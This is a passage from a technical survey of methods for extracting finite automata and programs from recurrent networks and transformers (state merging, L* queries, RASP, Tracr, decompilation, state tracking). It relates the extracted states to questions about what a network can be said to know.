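In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) start with far too many states and then reduce the number. They run the network on a sample of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every distinct beginning of a string in the sample. The string ab contributes three states: one for the empty string, one for a and one for ab. Each state is labelled with the network's answer (accept or reject) and its activation vector after reading that beginning.

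The tree only records the sample. To make it generalize, the algorithm merges two states when they have the same answer and the cosine similarity of their vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small threshold. The merged state inherits the transitions of both, which creates loops that let the automaton handle strings longer than any in the sample. A final minimization removes redundant states.

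The extracted automaton depends a good deal on the merging threshold κ. For the language of strings that repeat ab any number of times, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.4 the automaton was almost minimal. With κ = 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization then removed. A low threshold followed by minimization is therefore safer.

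The theoretical motivation is that a tanh network's activations move towards −1 and +1 as its weights grow, so only finitely many vectors remain in the limit. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two activation vectors correspond to the same limiting state if they are close enough to this limit and the angle between them is small enough. In the one-unit example, multiplying the weights 2 and 3 by an ever larger number leaves exactly three reachable values, −1, 0 and +1, one for each of the cells N, Z and P.

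The standard benchmark is the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis trained 100-unit networks to perfect accuracy on them and extracted automata using 300 sample strings per language, in five runs with different samples. State merging found the right automaton every time for six languages. On the seventh, its average accuracy was 99.6%, and three of the five automata were exactly right. k-means with 20 clusters did equally well on the first six, but its accuracy on the seventh was only 57%.

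They also found that the cells can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. On one of the languages, a network had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but the later version yielded a correct automaton from far fewer sample strings. For six of the seven languages, the number of states before minimization tended to fall as training continued. Some histories that had led to clearly different vectors apparently came to lead to nearly the same one. If we ascribe knowledge based on the unminimized states, such a network can lose knowledge during training without any change in its answers.

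*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) needs no threshold for the simple task of reporting, after each symbol, whether the number of ones so far is odd. In that task, two histories share a state only if they lead to the same activation vector. This partition is automatically closed, since identical vectors have identical successors. But it is finite only if the network sends many histories to one vector. The example network does not. In exact arithmetic, its state after +1 differs from its state after +1 followed by one or more zeros.

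### Learning an automaton by queries

The query methods go back to L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher", meaning anything that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a string and learns whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it submits an automaton and receives either confirmation that the automaton is correct or a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies.

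The algorithm keeps an observation table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the teacher's answer for the history followed by the continuation. The algorithm treats histories with identical rows as the same state. For example, the language to be learned might be the binary numbers divisible by 3, with the empty string counting as 0.

1. The table begins with the empty history and the empty continuation, for which the answer is yes. L* also tries the histories one symbol longer. The history 0 gets a yes and matches the existing row. The history 1 gets a no, so it becomes a second state.
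2. The extensions of 1 are 10 (two, so no) and 11 (three, so yes). Both match existing rows. The table now defines a complete automaton with two states, which accepts every string with an even number of ones.
3. An equivalence query returns the counterexample 101, which has two ones but stands for five. The automaton had put the histories 1 and 10 in one state, but appending a 1 tells them apart, so the continuation 1 becomes a new column.
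4. In the new column, 10 gets a no where 1 gets a yes. It becomes a third state. Its extensions match existing rows, and the resulting automaton is correct.

| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | remainder 1 |
| 10 | no | no | remainder 2 |
| 0 | yes | no | remainder 0 |
| 11 | yes | no | remainder 0 |
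| 100 | no | yes | remainder 1 |
| 101 | no | no | remainder 2 |

These states are the Nerode classes from the previous section. If two rows differ, the continuation in some column proves that the two histories are not equivalent. So as long as the teacher's answers are right, the table never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. L* starts with too few states and adds one only when an output requires it.

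### The network as teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because an exact answer is probably intractable and random strings may take a long time to reveal a small difference. The researchers therefore compare two simplified descriptions of the network and consult the network whenever the two conflict. One is the hypothesis, which is the automaton that L* proposes. The other is a partition of the network's state space, which starts as a single cell.

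1. The program explores the cells breadth first, much as Omlin and Giles do, with one activation vector standing for each cell. It follows the hypothesis in parallel and notes which hypothesis state goes with which cell.
2. If the network and the hypothesis give different answers for a string along the way, that string is a counterexample and goes back to L*.
3. If one cell turns out to go with two different hypothesis states, either the hypothesis or the partition is wrong. L* proposes only minimal automata, so some continuation separates the two states. The program appends it to both histories and runs both strings through the network.
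4. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, then the network really does behave differently after the two histories, and the cell is too coarse. The program splits the cell and restarts the comparison.
5. When the exploration ends without a conflict, the program accepts the hypothesis. If time runs out first, it returns the latest hypothesis.

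The program splits a cell by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side. The first split is much more aggressive, because the program tended to accept small, wrong automata when there were only a few cells. In the experiments, this split cut the space along the ten units with the largest gaps, which can produce about a thousand cells.

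Suppose we use this procedure on the example network and count a positive h as "accept". L* soon proposes two states, one for histories whose last non-zero signal was +1 and one for all others. The partition has only one cell, so it groups the empty history with the history +1, although the hypothesis puts them in different states. The network rejects the first and accepts the second, as the hypothesis predicts, so the cell has to be split. If we split it at, say, 0.5, the next comparison finds no conflict, and the program accepts the two-state automaton.

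Every counterexample in this procedure is a string on which the network and the hypothesis differ, and the program splits a cell only when a concrete pair of strings requires it. The extracted automaton is therefore never more complicated than the network's own behaviour. But the program can accept a wrong hypothesis, since both descriptions may omit the same fact about the network.

Weiss and colleagues used GRU and LSTM networks, two widely used recurrent designs. On the seven Tomita languages, the program found the correct automaton in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. In 36 cases the extraction finished with exactly the target language. In one case it stopped far too early, with two states instead of five. Other results show how much the size can vary:

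| Network trained on | States in extracted automaton | Agreement with the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three random 10-state languages, 50 units per layer | 11, 11 and 155 | 99.8% or more |
| Three random 10-state languages, 500 units per layer | 10, 10 and 10 | 99.9% or more |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 118 | 99.9% or more |
| Simple lists in a data format | 441 | 100% on all samples |
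| Simple email addresses | 134 | near chance |

The digits network shows why a large automaton is not always a failure of the method. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, and after 9.5 seconds L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. The program rejected that automaton 85 seconds later because the network accepted "aca11", which isn't in the language. The 118-state automaton describes the network's behavior more accurately than the correct automaton does. The email network also passed its tests perfectly but accepted "5x.nem", which contains no @ sign. In that case, the program ran out of time without finding a usable automaton.

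Weiss and colleagues compared their program with older methods on networks trained to recognize balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can recognize exactly. In 400 seconds it extracted automata that handled brackets nested up to eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When they used random sampling instead of the partition to find counterexamples, the automata reached only depth two or three, with 87% and 94% agreement. Clustering by k-means, with up to 100 clusters, did not produce a correct automaton for any depth. They also tried the grid of Omlin and Giles on the networks for random languages. Even with only two intervals per unit, 50 units give 2^50 boxes. The grid method did not produce a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, though the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

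### What each approach keeps

Query learning aims to recover the behavioural quotient, so it drops every distinction that never affects the outputs. On the example network, L* will never separate the histories +1, +1 and +1, 0. Under the extracted automaton, the network therefore does not know r (that the signal just received was +1) after +1, +1.

Clustering can keep this distinction, because the two histories lead to different activations, about 0.9999 and 0.963. With enough clusters, these fall into different cells, and if the cell containing 0.9999 has only states that follow a +1, the network knows r there. Whether this happens depends on k and on the recorded sample. The distinction also disappears if the analyst then minimizes the automaton, as nearly all the geometric methods do. Because the minimal automaton is unique, a geometric method that minimizes and a query method produce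 the same automaton if both describe the network's outputs correctly, and therefore give the same knowledge verdicts. The decision to minimize can affect these verdicts more than the choice between the two approaches.

I don't think either choice is right in general. Minimized states support claims about what the network's behaviour depends on, and they don't change with the number of clusters. Unminimized clusters can reveal information that the activations carry and the outputs don't show, but then the analyst must argue that the clusters aren't an artifact of the clustering settings.

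Query learning has a further drawback when the automaton's states are used as local states. The automaton assigns states to histories, and L* does not identify which activation vectors belong to each state. This is harmless if the automaton is exact, because histories that lead to the same vector also lead to the same minimal state. But if the automaton is wrong somewhere, the same vector may correspond to two automaton states, depending on how the network reached it. The automaton's state is then no longer a function of the network's state, and it records something about the past that the network may have lost.

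### Stability across seeds and settings

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared clustering with L* on more than 3,000 networks in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They used four network designs, the seven Tomita languages and four languages of balanced brackets, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They followed the method of Weiss and colleagues for L*.

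On fully trained Tomita networks, L* and clustering gave similarly accurate automata of very different sizes. For one language that needs four states, L* returned automata with more than 200 for some seeds, while clustering mostly stayed under ten. The gap was wider for networks whose training was stopped early, at between 85% and 90% accuracy. For two of the languages, L* failed to produce a valid automaton from LSTM and GRU networks, whereas clustering still gave fairly stable results. On the bracket languages, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was often 16 to 22 percentage points for L* automata with two of the designs, compared with 5 to 15 points for clustering.

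Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method. I think the evidence supports this for recovering a language, but much less clearly for describing a network. They scored the automata on labelled test strings, so an automaton that corrects the network's mistakes scores higher than one that reproduces them. They also used clustering to extract five automata of increasing size from each network and kept the one that did best on validation strings, but made only one attempt with L*. Some of the oversized L* automata, like the 118-state automaton for the digits network, may be accurate descriptions of networks that behave oddly.

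This can't explain everything, though. LSTM and GRU networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on the bracket languages, but many of the automata that L* extracted from them scored below 50%, so those automata cannot be faithful to the networks. Dave and colleagues observe that L* depended heavily on its initial counterexamples, especially for the bracket languages.

The network's design mattered at least as much as the extraction method. One of the four designs multiplies the input and the previous state instead of adding them, and for these networks the standard deviation was only 0.5 to 3 points with either method. Network size may also explain why clustering did well here and badly in the tests by Weiss and colleagues. Dave and colleagues deliberately kept their hidden layers small, while Weiss and colleagues used 50 to 500 units per layer.

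Variation across seeds can also come from either the network or the extraction, since a new seed changes both. Two networks that learned the same language in different ways may differ in what they know. To judge what one particular network knows, it is more relevant to hold the network fixed and vary the grid, the number of clusters, the merging threshold or the first counterexamples. Omlin and Giles did this for the grid. They extracted different minimized automata from a single network at q = 3, 6 and 8, and all of them classified the training set correctly, so agreement with the training data was not enough to determine which states the network has.

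Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend extraction to automata that can read infinitely many different inputs, such as vectors of real numbers, for which a table with one column per symbol is impossible. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* modifies the network's architecture and training to make the hidden states easier to cluster, because the goal is an accurate transducer, an automaton that turns one string into another. The resulting verdicts apply to the modified network and may not carry over to an ordinary one trained on the same data.

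## Finite states and programs in transformers

A recurrent network carries information about past inputs forward in one vector, so that vector is the obvious place to look for its local state. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no such vector. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) point out in *Thinking Like Transformers* that recurrent networks have a direct parallel in finite-state machines, while transformers have no familiar parallel.

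A transformer holds one vector for each position in its input and passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, averages the values using the match scores as weights, and adds the result to the vector at the query's position. A small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at a position into a prediction.

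In many transformers, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of earlier positions therefore never change, so software can store them. When a new symbol arrives, every layer reads the stored keys and values.

### Four candidates for the local state

The smallest candidate is the vector at the newest position just before the output layer. It determines the current output but may not determine later outputs. Suppose a transformer answers "yes" if the newest symbol equals the first one and "no" otherwise. It answers "yes" after both aa and bb, and the final vector may be the same in both cases because the output layer needs only this answer. If the next symbol is a, the right answer is "yes" for aaa but "no" for bba. The network can answer correctly in both cases because it attends to the first position again.

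The partition into single vectors is always closed in a recurrent network, but it may not be closed for the final vectors of a transformer, even though no partition is finer. If the final vector is the local state, the network in the example also doesn't know, after aa, that the first symbol was a, although it uses that fact one step later. Moses's rule of thumb is that the local state should contain the information the agent may use in deciding what to do, which suggests that the local state should include more than the final vector.

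All the stored keys and values together can serve as a transformer's state. They and the next symbol determine the next set of keys and values, so closure is automatic. But the set grows with every symbol, and it normally reveals which symbol stood at which position. The network then counts as knowing every fact that its input so far determines. Even a transformer that does no better than chance at saying whether the number of ones is odd would always count as knowing whether it is odd. This is the complete-history end of the range that Halpern and Moses described for processors, and what the network counts as knowing here hardly depends on what it has learned.

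A third option is to train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and use that network's vector. A fourth is to describe the transformer as a program and use the values of the program's variables.

| Candidate | Do it and the next symbol fix its next value? | Is it finite without further grouping? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector before the output layer | not in general | no |
| All stored keys and values | yes | no, and it grows with the input |
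| Vector of an imitating recurrent network | yes | no |
| Program variables at the newest position | not in general | in some kinds of program |

### Moore machines from the final vector

Adriaensen and Maene (2024) chose the final vector in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, which adapts the 2018 procedure that uses a recurrent network as the teacher for L*. A transformer does not compute its new final vector from the old one, so they treat the transformer as simulating a generalized transition function, which maps a whole string to the state it leads to.

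They extract Moore machines, which give each state a label from any finite set, whereas an ordinary automaton only labels states "accept" or "reject". This lets one method cover several training tasks. In character prediction, for example, the label is the set of symbols, including an end marker, that may validly come next. In state prediction, the label is the target automaton's state.

Their transformers had one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers. They trained the transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32, tested them on 1,000 strings of length 100, and ran each experiment three times. The table gives the results for state prediction. Both accuracy columns cover only the last ten positions of the test strings.

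| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Average length before its first error | Extracted machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that gave the target machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings that start with 1 | 0.650 | 59 | 0.650 | 2 of 3 |
| Strings of ones only | 1.000 | 101 (no errors) | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid with 2 squares | 1.000 | 101 (no errors) | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid with 3 squares | 0.950 | 77 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 |
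| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 0.996 | 88 | 0.996 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 1.000 | 45 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity (odd number of ones) | 0.458 | 17 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 |

In the grid languages, the two symbols are moves left and right along a row of squares, and a move off the edge has no effect. The results for brackets of depth 2 show a weakness in the measure. The transformers were right at the last ten positions of every test string, yet their first error came after 45 symbols on average. To ascribe knowledge of a language to a transformer, we also need it to be right in the middle of a string.

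The clear failure is parity, where the transformers made their first error well short of the training length and did no better than chance at the end of long strings. The extraction still returned the exact two-state parity machine in two of the three runs, in under a quarter of a second, presumably because it accepted the machine before reaching a string long enough to show the difference. Anyone who used that machine to judge what the transformer knows would wrongly conclude that it always knows whether the number of ones is odd. In the third run, the extraction ran out of time and returned a large machine.

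Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The table supports this, but state prediction is a favourable test because training the network to output the automaton's state pushes it to give different states different final vectors. If the network is trained only to answer yes or no, two histories that L* must keep apart can share a final vector, as aa and bb may in the example above, and then no way of splitting cells will separate them.

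The extracted machines were more informative about a flaw in how researchers train such networks. Many automata have a garbage state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. In the automaton that accepts only strings of ones, a single 0 leads to this state. Some studies train only on strings in the language, so the network never sees a string that reaches the garbage state. When Adriaensen and Maene trained a transformer this way on strings of ones, its accuracy on mixed test strings fell to zero, but the extracted machine agreed with it perfectly. That machine had a single state because it was the target machine without the garbage state.

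If that single state is the network's local state, the network does not know whether a 0 has occurred. But if the system contains only runs like those in training, no 0 occurs in any run, and the network knows this at every point. In this case, whether we ascribe knowledge to the network depends as much on the set of possible inputs as on the extraction.

Sequence accuracy, a common score for character prediction, also has a flaw. It counts a model as accepting a string if the model marks each symbol as valid before reading it and marks the end marker as valid after the last symbol. In the language of brackets of depth 1, where 0 opens and 1 closes, no string that starts with 00 is valid. The machine for the two-square grid is in the same state after 001 as after 01, so it marks 001 as a complete string. Sequence accuracy does not penalize this error, because the machine had already marked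 the second 0 as invalid, which is enough to reject the string. Adriaensen and Maene point out that, with suitable labels, the grid machine would therefore get a perfect score on a language it does not recognize. After 001, it does not know that the brackets are already broken, whereas the correct machine does.

### States from an imitating network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, assume that transformers have no state in the traditional sense and rely instead on stored queries, keys and values. They study BERT and two similar transformers, in which every position attends to every other, so adding a symbol also changes the vectors at earlier positions. They use the final vector at a special marker that stands for the whole string as the nearest thing to a state. They concede that nothing in the transformer leads from one such vector to the next, and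 that their state transitions are only a simulation.

Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network to supply the transitions. The network reuses the transformer's output layer. They trained it on the transformer's answers, including incorrect ones, and penalized differences between the two networks' final vectors. They then applied the 2018 procedure to the recurrent network.

On four of the seven Tomita languages, the transformer made no errors on the test data, and the surrogate and the automaton always agreed with it. On two others, which the transformer failed to learn, the automaton agreed with it about 76% of the time, though for one of these, agreement fell to 51% without the penalty. Some automata had around 30 states, although the language needs only a few. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer memorized long patterns instead of learning the rule. But recurrent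 networks can also produce oversized automata, so some of the extra states may come from the surrogate.

Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states correspond to the surrogate's vectors, not the transformer's. The objection seems right, and in one of the results for Parity, the automaton may not describe the surrogate either. The surrogate agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, and the automaton did so on 99.6%. If both figures come from the same strings, the automaton can agree with the surrogate on at most 50.3% of them.

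Even when all three models agree, the surrogate's vector is a local state of the surrogate, not of the transformer. On one Tomita language, the penalty reduced the average total difference between the two sets of vectors from 41.8 to 1.6. But this is an average over sampled strings, so two histories in the same cell of the surrogate may still be distinguishable to the transformer.

### RASP and compiled transformers

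Weiss and colleagues proposed a different kind of finite description, a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value per position. Operations on single positions correspond to MLPs. The operation "select" marks which positions attend to which, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. A three-line program computes what share of the symbols so far were x:

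```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input xacx, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the first line's values at the marked positions and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

This computation runs through the program line by line, processing all input positions at once. A modeller could therefore measure time in layers instead of symbols. At the fourth position, the local state initially contains only the symbol x and the index 3 (RASP counts positions from 0), which don't determine how many of the earlier symbols were x. After the third line, the local state also includes the value 1/2, so the position then knows that half of the first four symbols were x.

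A RASP program shows that some transformer could do a task in a certain way, but not that a trained transformer does it that way. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count how many distinct symbols are as frequent as the current one, using both the outputs and the attention patterns of their RASP program as training targets. It reached 99.9% accuracy.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) removed the uncertainty by starting from the program. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It first lists the program's operations and the values each variable can take, which are finite in number because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. For the program above, with two symbols and at most three positions, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr then builds an attention head or MLP for each operation and reserves a separate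 subspace of the network's vectors for each variable. In the compiled example, the vectors have 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.

A method for finding a network's variables can be tested on such a network by comparing its results with the actual variables. But knowing the variables does not settle which of them make up the local state. The share of x's so far, frac_prevs, is 1/2 after both xa and xacx. If the next symbol is x, it becomes 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second, so the share alone is not closed. Adding the index makes the state closed, because the share and the index together determine the number of x's. The network then also knows that number.

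Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. Their attention is always all-or-nothing, they often have more layers than necessary, and their vectors are much larger than usual (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). Lindner and colleagues trained compressed versions with smaller vectors. These versions dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in shared dimensions, so an observer could no longer read each variable from its own dimensions.

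### Training with discrete variables

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes networks that learn from data but have a finite set of named variables. In these Transformer Programs, each attention head reads particular variables and writes a new one to its own subspace. A basic head follows a rule that assigns one key value to each query value, and it copies a value from the nearest position that matches. Other heads can count matches within a bounded range. Each MLP is a lookup table.

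Gradient descent cannot search directly over such all-or-nothing choices, so during training the network uses mixtures of the options, which a "temperature" setting gradually sharpens. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the result into a Python program that behaves exactly like the final discrete network.

Their smallest example reads alternating letters and digits and, when a letter recurs, outputs the digit that followed it before. After a1b2b2a, it outputs 1. The learned program has two heads. The first copies the previous symbol to each position. The second looks for a position whose copied symbol equals the current letter and returns the digit there. The symbol, the position and the two heads' outputs are four variables with at most ten values each, so each position has at most 10,000 possible combinations.

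That local state is finite but not closed. After a1b2 and after a3b2, all four variables have the same values at the last position. If an a comes next, the answer is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, because the second head attends to the digit after the earlier a. A state that determines the program's future behavior must also include the variables at earlier positions. This is the discrete version of the choice between treating the final vector as the state and treating all the stored keys and values as the state.

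Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. Accuracy was above 99% on five of them, but only 75.7% on listing symbols by frequency. On longer inputs with larger vocabularies, the programs were less accurate than standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The programs are less tidy than those people write. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, a head attends to a 1 when it is at an early output position and to a 4 when it is at a later one. At the first two positions, the head's variable equals 1 exactly when the input contains a 1, so at those positions the program knows whether the input contains a 1.

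Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the method and scored an answer as correct only if every symbol in it was right. The best of their initial programs for listing symbols by frequency got 82.9% of individual output symbols right but only 16.5% of complete answers. A program that counts how often each symbol occurs was perfect on the test sample, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it wrongly answered 6 at every position.

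The Python code showed that the program output 6 because its output layer had no label for seven, which was never the answer in the training data. The counting head had still arrived at seven. If the program's variables are taken as its local state, the program knows that the symbol occurs seven times. Grouping states by output would hide this knowledge.

After retraining with larger counts, five networks of this kind answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. K depends on every point of the system, so an exhaustive check like this is the right standard for it, but it is feasible only for short inputs. For a related counting task, an automatic solver needed about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and did not finish checking length eight within eight hours.

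Lee and colleagues also found that the final discretization can change the network a great deal. In one run on addition, the network with mixtures answered 90.5% correctly, but the program extracted from it at the same moment got all the answer digits right in only 14.2% of cases. The program's variables belong to the discretized network, so they may not describe the network that gradient descent was improving.

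### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

The methods so far either build the transformer from a program or restrict how it learns. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way. They rewrite the network as a very long program, then delete the parts that do not affect its behaviour.

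The target language, D-RASP, keeps the soft attention weights of real transformers. A program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. A transformer's first-layer vector is the sum of a part that depends on the symbol and a part that depends on the position, say e + p. The match score between a query position and a key position is a product of the form

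(e + p)ᵀ M (e′ + p′) = eᵀMe′ + eᵀMp′ + pᵀMe′ + pᵀMp′,

where M is a matrix of learned weights. Each of the four terms becomes its own "select" line. The output of the head splits in the same way into a part that averages symbols and a part that averages positions, and both become new variables. Repeating this for every layer gives one variable for each path that information can take through the network.

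Layer normalization prevents this expansion because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which is not a linear operation. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed factor can replace this division. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer, and the program's variables determine the network's vectors at every layer.

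The drawback is that the program becomes very long as layers are added. With four heads per layer, the program has 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 lines for four. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces what flows through the connection with a learned constant. Training rewards closed gates and penalizes any change in the network's predictions. They prune in stages, starting with connections between whole components, so they never have to write out the full program's millions of lines. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple ready-made operations, such as "the key equals the query".

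They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the transformer at every position that counted in training. This measure is fairly strict, but it allows exceptions on up to 10% of inputs, while K allows none.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and Huang and colleagues tested both the networks and the programs on inputs of up to 150. At least one network generalized to the longer inputs on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method decompiled networks for all eight. Networks generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14. In this main comparison, it did not decompile any network that had failed to generalize.

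The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank to the same three lines. The first line computes each character's share of the string so far, the second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on this task with different random seeds. After pruning, the networks had seven different wiring diagrams, but all ten reduced to the same program.

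The link between generalization and short programs is imperfect. In the experiments with ten seeds per task, the method decompiled two networks for an interleaved majority task, although none of the ten generalized. It decompiled only seven for a copying task on which all ten generalized. The method failed on five languages despite generalization, including brackets of depth 3, although it succeeded for depths 2, 4 and 12. In those five networks, a fixed factor could not replace layer normalization.

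Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 but poor at the longest lengths. Three of the six became decompilable when the program had to match them only up to length 50. Huang and colleagues do not expect whole language models to reduce to short programs, but they think individual skills might.

Pruning affects knowledge much as minimizing an automaton does. In the full translation, the current symbol is always one of the variables, so the network knows which symbol it has just received. The three-line program keeps only the shares as its state. After a long input, the last symbol often can't be determined from the shares, and in those cases the network doesn't know it if the shares are taken as its local state.

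### Why a short program may still have infinitely many states

The variables in a D-RASP program can take real values, so the program is not yet a finite set of states. For example, the first line of the program for brackets of depth 4 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker among everything read so far. The second line uses these shares to determine which symbols may come next: an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end marker if none is.

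There is one start marker, so after n brackets its share is 1/(n + 1). The three shares therefore determine the length of the input and the exact number of brackets of each kind. In exact arithmetic they can take infinitely many values, and a network with the shares as its local state knows how many brackets it has read. The task requires far less information, because grouping the shares by the number of open brackets, from zero to four, gives five cells that are closed on valid inputs and predict every output. With these cells as its states, the network knows how many brackets are open but not how many it has read.

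Real hardware rounds numbers, which makes the set of values finite. Huang and colleagues prove that a certain class of D-RASP programs with rounding computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, an existing dialect based on counting. But a program with finitely many values at each position is not necessarily a finite automaton. Suppose a program averages +1 for every one and −1 for every zero to decide whether ones outnumber zeros. After 1 and after 11, the average is 1. Another 0 brings it to 0 in the first case and to 1/3 in the second, so the current average and the next symbol do not determine the next average. Rounding does not change this, because no finite automaton can track an unlimited lead. The program can do the task only because it recomputes the average over the whole input at every step.

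## Finite-state models of large language models and agents

The transformers described so far had a few layers, and most of them learned a single small task. Large language models learn from many kinds of text, and nobody can check them on all their inputs or write out their full programs. Some researchers test a model's activations for finite states, and others build an automaton from its visible behavior.

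### States in a model that writes down its steps

A transformer that writes down its intermediate results, a practice called chain of thought, carries a compact state from one step to the next in its own text. A transformer that recomputes everything from the whole input doesn't need such a state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 124 to 744 million parameters to use chain of thought. Each task has 60 states and 60 possible inputs, and a fixed table gives the next state for each of the 3,600 combinations. In the easiest task, the model adds numbers modulo 60. In the hardest, it composes rearrangements of five objects. The model reads the whole input sequence, then writes the state after each input.

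To find the components that matter, they ran interchange interventions (also called activation patching) on one component at a time, using pairs of prompts with different correct next states. The first MLP had a large effect at the position of the current input, as did the last few MLPs at the position of the latest written state. Individual attention heads had little effect.

They then found the 60 combinations to which each neuron in these late MLPs contributed most. In the last MLP, they could match 90.0% of the neurons to the combinations that lead to a particular state. A match required an overlap score of only 0.2 (chance gives 0.017), but about 15.5% of the neurons matched perfectly. At any given step, two prompts activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state and almost entirely different ones if they didn't, so the sets of active neurons behave like cells.

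The written text carries the state from one step to the next. When Zhang and colleagues falsified an older entry, the model's next answer was still almost always right, but when they falsified the latest entry, accuracy fell to 0.017, about what guessing among 60 states would give. If every written state is correct in every run, the active neurons determine the true state, so the model knows it. If the system also includes runs with a false latest entry, the same neurons can be active when the true state is different. Even in runs without errors, the model then doesn't know the true state, only which state follows from the latest entry and the current input.

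Training on falsified entries raised accuracy to 0.896. The retrained model apparently recovered the correct state from activations at an earlier position instead of relying only on the latest entry. Long inputs remained a problem. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 52.7% at length 23 and none at length 30.

### Tracking without step-by-step updates

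Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that get no such written record. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. They found no sign that the models updated the order one step at a time.

Instead, the models combined rearrangements in blocks that doubled in length with each layer. With eight rearrangements, a₀ to a₇, the vector at the last position holds the combined effect of a₆ and a₇ after one layer, of a₄ to a₇ after two, and of all eight after three. This calculation does not use the order of the objects after seven rearrangements. As evidence, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer. The number of positions they had to restore to bring back the original answer grew exponentially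 with the depth of the layer.

Other models first computed the parity of the current order (whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of swaps) and then worked out the rest in blocks. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Models that used blocks alone usually performed better on longer sequences.

Two models can therefore give the same answers while their middle layers know different things. After a long sequence, a middle layer of the second kind of model already determines the parity. In the first kind, a middle layer determines only the effect of a recent block, if its vector holds nothing else. The probes that Li and colleagues used, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact off a vector, do not measure knowledge directly, because K requires only that the vector determine the fact, however hard it is to read off. In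 some models of the first kind, no linear probe could find the parity at any layer, even though the final layers determine the order of the objects, which determines the parity.

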